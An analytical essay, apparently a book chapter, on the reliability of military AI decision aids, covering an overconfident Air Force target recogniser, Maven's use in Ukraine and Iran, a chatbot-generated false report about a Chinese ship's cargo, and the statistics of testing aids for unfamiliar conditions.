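In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well when it had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. The testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the scene from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90 per cent.

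This was a small change compared with the moored barges. The objects were still missiles, and any engineer could have listed the viewing angle and the number of missiles in advance as things that might vary. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls such programs brittle because they cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She attributes this to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others.

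Makers of driverless cars deal with brittleness by collecting more data. Armed forces find this harder because Russian and Chinese missiles are more difficult to photograph than pedestrians. Military archives also hold mostly overhead imagery. But a general shortage of data may not explain the Air Force program's failure, because it failed on a near-vertical view, which is close to what the archives have most of. Many researchers now fill gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. A recogniser trained that way depends on the accuracy of the image generator, much as the TigerClaw commanders depended on their simulator.

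Simpson did not give the number of images or the exact score for the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change lowered the score. It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. If the program only had to detect whether a missile was present, 25 per cent would be worse than tossing a coin, so the figure probably measures a harder task, such as finding and labelling every missile.

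### Why confidence need not fall with accuracy

Simpson was more worried by the confidence than by the accuracy. A staff can work around a tool that is often wrong if the tool also reports low confidence when it is wrong. This one did not. Suppose the 90 per cent was an average over all its answers, and let w be the average confidence of the wrong ones. Even if the program had been 100 per cent confident in every right answer,

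w = (0.90 − 0.25 × 1) / 0.75 ≈ 0.87.

If the recogniser was less confident in its right answers, its average confidence in its wrong answers, w, was higher still. A rule that discarded every answer given with less than 50 per cent confidence would have kept at least 73 per cent of the wrong ones.

A program is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Developers usually check this on data much like the training data, so calibration has the same limitation as the success rate S in the first section.

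The usual method of calculating confidence shows how the two can come apart. An image recogniser typically reduces a picture to a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a score z for each label it knows. It then converts the scores to confidences with the formula

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the labels. The confidences always add up to 1, so the formula divides certainty among the known labels and leaves nothing for "something else" unless the developers add such a label. With only two labels, the result depends on the difference d between their scores:

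p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

A difference d of 2.2 gives a confidence of 90 per cent. But d measures how far the picture lies on one side of the boundary between the labels, and a picture can be far from that boundary without resembling any training example. If the scores are simple weighted sums of the features, an unfamiliar view that doubles every feature's value raises d to 4.4 and the confidence to 99 per cent. The nearest-cluster classifier in the first section had a similar fault, because it compared an observation's distances to the clusters only with each other.

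Training tends to make this worse. The usual training procedure rewards higher confidence in correct answers even after the program gets every training example right, so the scores keep growing. Developers can compensate by dividing all scores by a constant. Dividing by 2 would turn the 90 per cent above into 75 per cent. But they choose the constant using data they already have, and if a program is right 90 per cent of the time on oblique views, they have no reason to lower its confidence.

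The Air Force has not published the design of its recogniser, so this is only a possible explanation of the result. Still, it gives reason to qualify Simpson's remark that the fault lay with the training data and not with the algorithm. Training on overhead images would probably have improved the recogniser's accuracy on overhead views, but it could still give a confident wrong answer on the next unfamiliar view unless the developers added a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

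This result applies more directly to aids trained in games than any other in this section. A policy that chooses from a fixed list of moves often computes its probabilities with the same formula, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning likewise stayed high until late in the games it lost to the cyclic attack. An enemy can also exploit the fault. Simpson took the test as a reminder of how vulnerable such programs are to spoofed data, but he did not conclude that the Air Force should give up on automatic recognition.

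### Maven in Ukraine and Iran

The best-known system of this kind used in war is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, compares it to a digital spotter that searches thousands of hours of surveillance video and flags objects such as enemy vehicles. The article also describes an exercise in which the Army's V Corps used Maven in a simulated defence of NATO's eastern flank. Such exercises give staff practice with Maven, but its recognition algorithms learn from labelled pictures.

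*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book *Project Maven* by Manson (2026), reports that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021–22 the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, where they had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Snow is foreseeable, and more pictures can fill that gap in the training data. The damaged tanks are more like the barges, because the fighting produced them and an archive of intact vehicles contains nothing like them. They also call for a different response, since a tank without a turret is usually no longer worth a missile.

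In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training pictures came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell in other surroundings. These tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer versions may do better. The tests also do not measure the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing, because analysts review what the software flags.

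The Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, was a much larger trial. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. These figures don't show how many targets were correctly identified, and an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 130 wrong targets. Despite the article's title, the former officials it cites say the systems largely did what their programmers intended. One of them, Steven Feldstein, argues that commanders use targeting systems to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. If he is right, even a perfectly accurate recogniser could have contributed to the disappointment, because its task never included judging whether more strikes would win the war.

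The war's worst reported targeting error seems to have had a different cause from the one in Simpson's test. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter re Minab 7.13.26* (2026), a group of senators cited reports that the strike had killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. They also cited press accounts of a military investigation, which was then still under review. According to those accounts, an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site no longer looked like a naval facility. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senators later pointed to public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data for the strike.

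If these accounts are correct, the database still listed a naval facility after the site had become a school. Such an error is harder to catch than an unfamiliar picture because the entry looks normal and would pass a check for unusual inputs. A program could process it correctly and still recommend a strike on the school. Training on more varied battles would not help either. Maven's role in choosing this target remains unclear.

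Evidence from Maven's earliest use is no more encouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars and found no evidence that the software reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased when the military introduced Maven, but that alone does not show that Maven was responsible, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the places attacked also affect civilian harm. The findings do count against the claim that better recognition makes strikes safer in practice.

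### The report on the Chinese ship

The second case involves text instead of images. On 18 September 2026 Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that a false report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Other outlets have retold CNN's story in detail, and their versions agree on most of the sequence:

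1. An analyst at Special Operations Command put a question to a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot's answer drew on public information and on secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other emissions. It wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI a second time, to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
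4. Commanders treated the report as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed teams got ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.
5. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage.

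The formatting in the third step may have done as much harm as the original mistake because, as Ynetnews points out, decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. Someone reading an answer in a chat window can see that it came from an AI. The second use of AI removed that cue and added no evidence about the cargo. The confident plans in WARBENCH had a similar effect, because their tone hid how much of the briefing the models had ignored.

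CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, but only two are cited for the preparations to board. One source called the report on the ship "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the claim about war is a judgement about how China would have reacted. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not respond to CNN. The many later articles repeat the same four sources and add no independent confirmation.

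CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The second question may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official described the government's internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", a remark that Hindustan Times also reports. The particular model and version do matter, because error rates differ widely between models. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report passed through, or whether the analyst knew of the mistake before sending it. It is also unclear what made officials look again, though a routine check would be more reassuring than one officer's hunch.

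### Distribution shift or fabrication

Several outlets call the error a hallucination, and The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion. That is quite possible, though the known facts fit other explanations too. If the chatbot did make it up, the case has little to do with unfamiliar inputs, because language models also fabricate answers to everyday questions.

The chatbot may have misread real data, for example by mistaking an industrial pump or valve for part of an enrichment plant. Manifests are full of codes and abbreviations, and a model has probably seen few texts that combine a manifest with intercepted messages, since governments keep such messages secret. Such a mistake would be an error due to distribution shift. Or the tool may have merged the records of two different ships. The question may also have influenced the answer. The United States was at war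 with Iran partly over nuclear weapons, and an analyst who asks a chatbot whether a cargo could serve a weapons programme makes a "yes" more likely.

The accounts differ on who combined the public and secret information. Most say the chatbot did, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed it the mixture. In that case, the chat log contains everything the model was given, and an investigator can check the answer against it line by line. If the chatbot searched the databases, the investigator also needs a record of what it retrieved.

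With those records, the two main explanations lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | If the cause was distribution shift | If it was ordinary fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| The material the chatbot used | Contains an item it could have misread | Contains nothing like a nuclear component |
| Answers when the same question is repeated | Mostly the same error | Cargo varies from answer to answer |
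| Tests on manifests with known cargoes | Errors concentrated in unusual manifests | Errors about as common in ordinary manifests |

The first two comparisons are suggestive at best. A model can repeat the same fabrication every time, particularly if its settings allow little randomness, and it may invent a nuclear component even when the manifest contains an ambiguous valve. The third comparison is the most informative, but it requires many examples. If the model misidentified 2 per cent of ordinary cargoes and 10 per cent of those in unusual manifests, a tester would need roughly 140 manifests of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The result might also show that both explanations are partly right, because unfamiliar material can make a model fabricate more often.

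The remedy depends on the cause. If the trouble was shift, the command should test its chatbot on the kinds of records its analysts use and flag the kinds it has not tested. If it was ordinary fabrication, requiring a link from every claim to its supporting record would help more. Neither measure would have stopped a report based on a record that was wrong, as the Minab record seems to have been.

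It is also possible that the chatbot was performing as well as usual. Nuclear components are extremely rare among ships' cargoes, so even an accurate tool would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one suspicious ship in 10,000 carries such components, and that a tool identifies 99 per cent of those ships and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The chance that a flagged ship really carries them is

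(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09.

About ten in eleven alarms would then be false, even without any distribution shift. These numbers are invented, but the argument holds for any finding this rare. The problem would not show up in a test on a balanced set, with as many nuclear cargoes as innocent ones, because about 99.9 per cent of the tool's alarms there would be correct.

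TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million people in the department used its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. If one answer in a million contained an error as serious as this one, there would have been dozens of such errors. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. That somewhat favours ordinary fabrication as the explanation, although nobody has published the other cases.

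The three senators who pointed to outdated data at Minab, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, want an inquiry into both that strike and the false report on the ship. According to Gulf News, they want the departments' internal watchdogs, the inspectors general, to have unrestricted access, and they want to know whether there have been other serious failures that the government has not disclosed. Their letter refers to a "potential AI-hallucination", and the public evidence doesn't establish more than that. Outsiders can't yet run the first of the three comparisons, but inspectors could run all of them if they obtained the chat log, the model version and the true manifest.

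## What test-data coverage can and cannot guarantee

If the missile recogniser failed because most of its training pictures came from one angle, its developers could have foreseen the problem by counting the pictures from each angle. Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the US Naval Air Warfare Center in China Lake, California, wants the Navy to do this kind of counting routinely. He works on tactical decision aids and co-wrote the island-landing study by Johnson and colleagues. *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (Nagy, 2021) proposes two measurements of training data for safety boards to examine before they approve a learned function, meaning software whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. The Navy's ordnance safety office funded the work because it doubted that its usual hazard analysis would suit such software.

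### Measuring the training data

Nagy argues that testing a program's output cannot show what its training data lacked, so reviewers should inspect the data directly. He uses "attribute" to mean one piece of information in a training example, such as a radar reading, a message from another unit or a visible part of an object in a picture. He uses "modality" to describe how the attributes reach the program. In modality 1 they come from several separate sources, such as a radar and a radio link. In modality 2 they all come from a single source, such as a camera. Modality 3 mixes the two and is the hardest to reproduce realistically.

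The modality of the data affects what happens when a sensor fails. If one of several separate sensors fails, the others still deliver their attributes, and software can filter out the faulty one. If the only camera blurs, every attribute in the picture degrades at once, and filtering is much harder. Nagy calls data "missing" when a sensor, a link or a person has failed, and "sparse" when everything works but there is nothing to report. His software passed on no value in either case. An air-defence crew would want to distinguish the two, since a radar screen can be empty either because nothing is in the sky or because the radar is jammed.

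Developers prepare a program for missing attributes by ranking them as primary or secondary. Primary attributes are normally available, and secondary attributes are backups for when primary ones are absent. Nagy tested this in a mock weapons programme with 17 attributes and five classes for the software to recognise, using 15,000 randomly generated simulated examples, some with attributes left out.

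Nagy's Training Set Alignment Test measures how well the training data reflects the mission's priorities. Developers rank the attributes by their importance to the mission and again by how often they occur in the training data, then calculate how well the two rankings agree. Perfect agreement scores 100 per cent, and he would reject anything below 50 per cent. One of his classes, labelled LT, scored 80 per cent.

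The other measurement, Source to Attribute Ratios, checks quantities. For each class, developers calculate two fractions:

σ = primary attributes / all attributes

δ = primary examples / all examples

LT has five primary and five secondary attributes, so σ is 0.5. If two-thirds of its examples were primary, δ would be 0.67. Reviewers plot the two fractions on a grid already divided into green, yellow and red zones. Two of Nagy's classes were in the green zone, two in the yellow and one in the red. For a class in the red zone, developers must explain how they will supervise the program when something unexpected happens.

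Nagy adds that the number of examples can mislead if the examples resemble one another. This was also a problem with the thousands of DASH solutions to 20 problems. The number of attributes can mislead in the same way. A smile moves both corners of the mouth, so a developer should count the two corners as one attribute.

He uses his mock programme to show why priorities matter. By his count, the attributes of the five classes can be present or absent in 9,580 different combinations. This figure is wrong, since the entries in his table add up to 9,331 and some of them are impossible. The table gives 2,026 combinations for each of two classes with ten attributes, but ten attributes allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The error barely affects his argument, because once each attribute can also take a range of numerical values, no training set can contain every combination and developers have to choose which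 to include.

The measurements would expose careless choices, such as including almost no examples with a backup sensor. But they compare the data with the developers' own ranking of what matters, so an attribute that nobody ranked cannot lower either score. Nagy therefore goes too far when he claims that they ensure "a match between the training data set and reality". He reports no experiment on whether programs trained on high-scoring data make fewer mistakes, and he leaves deliberate enemy attacks to future work.

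His rule that primary examples should outnumber secondary ones is also debatable. It helps a program's average performance, because normal conditions are the most common. But in the wildfire experiments, practice in the harder scenario carried over to the easier one much better than the reverse. A developer who worries most about broken sensors and lost links might reasonably include these failures more often than they occur in the real world.

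### The claim of catastrophic failure

A year later, Nagy (2022) made the much stronger claim, in *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, that unbounded information, which nobody can list in advance, has caused AI decision aids for battle to fail "catastrophically". A first-hand report of such a failure would be the most direct evidence available on whether these aids can be trusted.

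Nagy names no system, test or date. He cites two legal articles, neither of them about military software. Cooter (2000), in *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law*, examines how informal rules support formal ones, with examples such as dog owners who clean up after their pets and smokers in airports. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, explains why inventions such as railways and in vitro fertilisation cause problems for the law.

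In the 2021 paper, Nagy cites the same two articles in a passage on driverless cars, where they make sense. He cites Bennett Moses for the point that existing laws may not fit such cars, and Cooter for the point that manufacturers may lack incentives to make them safe. The references most likely ended up in the wrong place in the later paper. The slides for his talk, *Two gaps that need to be filled in order to trust AI* (Nagy, 2022), repeat the argument about surprise in war but leave out the claim of catastrophic failure.

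Other work from the same naval research programme does not supply the missing evidence. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warns that AI may fail suddenly, in unanticipated ways and for reasons that are hard to trace, but she presents this as a challenge for designers and describes no actual case. No test report of a battle decision aid failing catastrophically on unbounded inputs appears to be public. Nagy may know of unpublished tests, given his job, but outsiders have only his statement. The documented failures, such as the missile recogniser's drop to about 25 per cent accuracy and KataGo's losses to the ring attack, make his claim plausible but are too narrow to confirm it.

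Nagy also argues that nobody can predict how a program will behave on unbounded data, so nobody should trust it there. This is a better argument than the one from past failures, and it doesn't depend on a catastrophe having happened. An aid might handle a new situation well, but we can't calculate how likely that is from its test results, and some simple mathematics shows why.

### Covering every pair of conditions

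Suppose a developer builds an air-defence aid for a ship. It receives radar tracks and recommends which to engage and with which interceptor. The developer lists 12 factors that could affect the right answer, including the type and number of attackers, their height, the weather, jamming and nearby airliners, and gives each factor four possible values. The number of combinations is

4¹² = 16,777,216.

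At one test a minute, running them all would take about 32 years. Test engineers therefore often settle for covering every combination of two factors. Twelve factors form 66 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so the tests have to include

66 × 16 = 1,056

pairs of values. This takes surprisingly few tests, because each one contains 66 of the pairs at once. At least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. Random choice is less efficient. Thirty random tests would miss about 150 pairs, and even 100 would probably miss one or two.

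If the aid always fails when heavy jamming coincides with a low-flying attacker, tests that cover every pair of conditions will expose the fault, provided the evaluators can recognise a bad recommendation. The guarantee is weaker for intermittent faults. If the aid fails in one out of ten such raids and the tests include only one such raid, they will probably miss the fault.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss faults that need three. Three factors with four values each have 64 combinations, so 30 tests contain fewer than half of them. Covering every combination of three factors would take at least 64 tests and usually many more. Engineers find pairwise testing useful because many faults in ordinary software need only one or two conditions. A learned function may have more complicated faults. KataGo's blind spot, for example, depended on the arrangement of a large part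 of the board.

None of these tests covers a factor missing from the list. If the developer never thought of attackers launched from fishing boats, no test will include them, and the record will still show that the aid passed all 1,056 pairs. Thinking of a missing factor is much harder than testing it. A thirteenth factor with four values would raise the number of combinations to 67 million but the number of pairs only to 1,248.

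Nagy gives a historical example of how much a long list can cover. He quotes Admiral Chester Nimitz, who said in 1960 that officers at the US Naval War College had fought the war with Japan so often in their games that nothing surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. Nimitz was speaking 15 years after the war, and people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were. Still, the games apparently prepared the Navy for most of what happened, although many players over many years did not imagine one of the war's most dangerous tactics.

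Nagy proposes handling such surprises by listing effects instead of causes. In his aid, each thing a plan depends on, such as a fuel depot or a runway, has a value of one when it is available and zero when it is not. The program sets these values to zero one at a time and prepares an alternative for each loss. A backup plan for a destroyed runway works whether a missile, a saboteur or a suicide pilot destroyed it, so nobody needs to predict the cause. A finite list can therefore cover considerably more surprises, but not those that take nothing away. In the island landing, the barges leave every Blue ship and missile available, but firing might kill several hundred civilians.

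### What a clean record is worth

Covering every pair shows which conditions the developer has tried, but it gives no failure rate. To estimate one, testers need a random sample from the operational distribution, meaning the situations the aid will meet in service with their real frequencies. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance that the aid passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on p:

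(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on an aid's failure rate is 1 per cent. The actual rate may be lower, but an aid that failed in more than 1 per cent of raids would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. After 20 tests without a failure, the bound is 14 per cent, so a perfect score on DASH's 20 problems would have been compatible with a failure rate of one in seven. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

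These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Like the DASH solutions, 300 slight variations on ten recorded raids may provide little more evidence than ten tests, which would put the bound closer to 26 per cent than to 1 per cent. The program must also stay the same. If the aid fails test 150 and the developer repairs it, the count has to start again, because the first 149 tests were of a different program. Without a repair, one failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

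The hardest condition to meet is random sampling from the operational distribution, since nobody has a record of future battles. Johnson writes that the US military already has some of the data it needs for AI, has other data but does not save them, and would have to produce the rest through simulation, fleet exercises or wargames. Tests drawn from exercises put a bound on the failure rate in exercises. The same bound holds in battle only if the exercises resemble battle closely enough, and running more of the same exercises cannot show whether they do. Saving the data that the services now discard would be a cheap improvement. Johnson and her colleagues in Monterey have been designing a central library to help naval developers find and check such data.

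Tests chosen to cover every pair include far more rare combinations than real service would, so they cannot also serve as a random sample. Thirty passes on such a set do not justify an upper bound of 3/30, or 10 per cent, on the failure rate in service. A careful test programme needs one set of tests to look for faults and another to estimate how often they matter.

### How often something new turns up

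Testers can estimate how much of the operational distribution they have not seen yet. The method carries the names of the British mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose analysts take 300 raids at random from service records and sort them into types. If N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next raid will be of an unseen type is

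N₁ / n.

With 30 types that occur once, the estimate is 30/300, or 10 per cent. To see why the method works, imagine taking each raid out of the sample in turn and checking whether its type still occurs among the other 299. For 30 of the 300 raids it does not, because each is the only example of its type.

The estimate has a sizeable margin of error, about five percentage points either way if another 15 types occurred twice. It also depends on how finely the analysts sort the raids. If they call every raid an "air attack", there is one type and the estimate is zero, but if they treat every exact speed and height as a separate type, almost every raid is unique and the estimate is close to 100 per cent. A type is useful if the aid performs about equally well on all the raids in it, and the analysts may not know where those boundaries lie.

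The Good–Turing estimate also needs a random sample. If designers wrote the 300 raids themselves, the number of types that occur once reflects only their own habits. Even a good estimate doesn't predict what the new type will be or how well the aid will handle it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A simple formula shows how much the unseen types can matter. Let q be the share of inputs in service that are unfamiliar to the aid, p_in its failure rate on familiar inputs, and p_out its failure rate on unfamiliar ones. The total failure rate is

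(1 − q) × p_in + q × p_out.

Take q = 10 per cent from the Good–Turing example and p_in = 1 per cent from the 300 clean tests, and assume that the aid fails on half of all unfamiliar raids. The total is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 per cent, nearly six times the failure rate on familiar raids. The table shows how it changes with each of the three figures:

| Unfamiliar share q | Failure rate on familiar raids | Failure rate on unfamiliar raids | Total failure rate |
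|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 25% | 3.4% |

More tests on familiar raids can lower only the first term. Even if the aid never failed on those raids, the total would still be 5 per cent. Halving either the share of unfamiliar raids or the failure rate on them would lower the total far more.

A total failure rate of 5.9 per cent is consistent with 300 tests without a failure only if the tests left out the unfamiliar raids, as tests from the same source as the training data usually do. If the tests had been a random sample of the operational distribution, about 30 would have been of unfamiliar types, and an aid with that failure rate would have had about one chance in 80 million of passing all 300.

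The 50 per cent figure is invented, and testers cannot directly measure the real one. They can estimate it roughly by leaving one known type of raid out of the training data, testing the aid on it, and repeating this for other types. This measures how well the aid handles types that are new to it but known to its developers. It could do worse on types that the developers had not anticipated either.

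### When the enemy chooses the input

All the figures so far assume that situations arise with fixed frequencies, as weather does, but an enemy can change these frequencies on purpose. Suppose the air-defence aid always fails when slow drones follow an airliner's route, never fails otherwise, and such raids make up 1 per cent of all raids. The measured failure rate of 1 per cent is then correct. If the enemy discovers this weakness and uses such raids 30 per cent of the time, the failure rate rises to 30 per cent, although the aid has not changed.

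Three hundred clean tests are still sound evidence about the old mixture of raids, but they give no bound for the new one. The enemy can also raise q directly by inventing a new kind of raid. The Good–Turing estimate cannot account for this, because it predicts from past events on the assumption that conditions stay the same.

Against an intelligent enemy, the aid's worst-case performance is what matters, and random tests rarely reveal it, as with the Go program KataGo. Developers can train an adversary to search for weaknesses, and a successful attack proves that one exists. But failed attacks, however many, don't prove that the aid has no weaknesses, because the adversary may not have been good enough to find them.

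An enemy has limited freedom to exploit the aid's weaknesses. He may not know which raids defeat it, and he has to fight with the weapons, fuel and crews he has. Much of what goes wrong in a battle is also accidental. Rain, broken sensors and badly typed reports occur regardless of where the aid is weak, so average failure rates remain useful for them. A test report would be more informative if it gave separate results for accidental situations and those an enemy can select.

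### A bound for changed conditions

Computer scientists have tried to work out how much worse a program can become when its inputs change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the best-known result in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It applies to programs that sort inputs into two classes, as the air-defence aid does when it labels a track hostile or harmless. Let S be the source, where developers trained and tested the program, and T the target, where crews will use it. The error rate of a program h then satisfies

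ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the error rate already measured on the source. The distance d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs are for programs of the same kind as h. Any two such programs disagree with each other at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and the distance is twice the largest gap between those rates across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single program of this kind could achieve.

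Developers can estimate the distance without knowing which tracks were hostile. They mix equal numbers of tracks from exercises and from service, and train another program to guess where each one came from. If the best program of the relevant kind is right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, half the distance is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. With an error rate of 1 per cent in exercises and a λ of 2 per cent, the error rate in service is at most 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 per cent. If the program is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit rises to 93 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

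The bound is an upper limit, so the real error rate may be much lower. But calculating it requires a sample of inputs from the place where the aid will work, and nobody has one before a war. Developers also need to know λ or assume it is small. To measure it, they would need service tracks with correct labels, and with enough of those they could test the aid directly.

A small distance alone does not guarantee that a program will be accurate in service. Suppose the enemy starts flying bombers along an airline route at an airliner's speed and height. The tracks look the same as before, so the distance may be close to zero, but the correct label for some of them has changed from harmless to hostile. No program that sees only those tracks can be right in both exercises and service, so λ becomes large. A check for unusual inputs would not detect the change either.

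With limited samples, the bound also needs a term that grows with the complexity of the programs. For large neural networks, this term is often so big that the bound on the error rate exceeds 100 per cent. The theorem is most useful for showing what a developer would have to know before claiming that a test result carries over. The developer of a decision aid for a future war lacks at least two of these facts, the distance and λ.

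### Test rules and the case for partial coverage

American test rules reflect some of these difficulties. When Nagy wrote in 2021, the Navy relied on MIL-STD-882E, a military standard for system safety, and on software handbooks that predate most learned functions. He intended his measurements as evidence for the board that reviews the safety of naval weapons. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Such a test comes much closer to sampling the operational distribution than a developer's own simulator can.

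The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, calls for tests showing that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. This is the right standard for the drones behind the airliner, but the directive applies to weapons, not to planning aids that only advise a staff. Testers must also still decide what counts as realistic, and they may leave out enemy behavior they failed to imagine.

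Partial coverage is still worth having because many failures have ordinary causes. Cloud caused problems for some of the DASH tools, as snow did for Maven in Ukraine, and the missile recogniser failed when the number of missiles and the viewing angle changed. Test designers could have included all of these factors, and a few dozen well-chosen tests could have exposed such faults before the software reached a crew. In the air-defence example, moving half the unfamiliar raids into the familiar group would cut the total failure rate from 5.9 to 3.5 per cent. In a war with thousands of raids, that would prevent many bad recommendations, though not all of them.

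A partial guarantee can do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. A report that an aid "passed 100 per cent of its tests" makes this mistake more likely, as does a green zone on one of Nagy's grids. In his 2022 paper, Nagy still wants human oversight wherever lives or property are at stake, however well an aid has performed in games and tests.

Safety boards could reduce the risk by requiring developers to provide a list of the tested factors and values along with the score. On the night of the island landing, the staff could then check it for the conditions they faced. They might find that the tests had covered rain, decoys and a silent radar, but not a line of barges with people on board.

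## Recognising unfamiliar situations: DARPA's novelty programme

A list of tested conditions protects a staff only if someone compares it with the situation at hand. An aid that could detect when a situation was unlike those it was trained on would save the staff that step, and might also react to conditions missing from the list. Between 2019 and 2023 DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded ten teams to build such software. The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), lists decision support among the military uses of AI that must cope with new situations. Most of the SAIL-ON software played games, so the results apply more directly to policies trained in a simulator than to language models.

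### How the evaluators hid their changes

DARPA defines novelty as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption about the agents, their environment or the way they interact. Researchers had often tested their systems on changes they had invented themselves, so the changes could not surprise them. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme had six separate teams of evaluators invent the changes. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall between these evaluators and the ten teams of developers. Ted Senator, a co-author of the article, managed SAIL-ON for DARPA.

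In each trial, a program played a series of games, such as Monopoly, Minecraft or Angry Birds. It had trained on the normal game, and the trial began with normal games. At a point not disclosed to the program, the evaluators changed something and kept the change for the rest of the trial. A baseline program that could not adapt played the same series for comparison.

The evaluators scored detection and performance separately. For detection, they counted the trials in which the program reported a change only after it had happened, the number of games it needed to notice, and the trials with a false alarm. One of the performance scores was

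NRP = (program's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before the change).

If the baseline wins 75 per cent of normal games and the program wins 60 per cent of changed ones, the program's NRP is 0.8. Another score compared the program with the baseline after the change, because a change can make the game harder for both.

The changes were new to the developers, although they knew the general types to expect. An evaluator had to think of each change and program it. Holder and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-world task is one nobody has considered yet, which no evaluator can put in a simulator.

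### Novelty in a simulated air strike

Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, applied SAIL-ON's types of novelty to a small battle called Scenario Zero. A Blue fighter jet under an AI program's control must destroy a Red ammunition depot and avoid two missile launchers nearby. The table gives examples of each type, from chess and from the air strike:

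| Type | Change in chess | Change in Scenario Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A civilian town or embassy stands nearby |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | The launchers' missiles fly further |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A launcher becomes mobile, or is a decoy |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places | A sensor fails and sends nothing |
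| Interactions | Capturing a piece costs the player one too | A sensor sends false data |
| Environment | All pieces advance a square every three turns | Every order to fire takes effect late |
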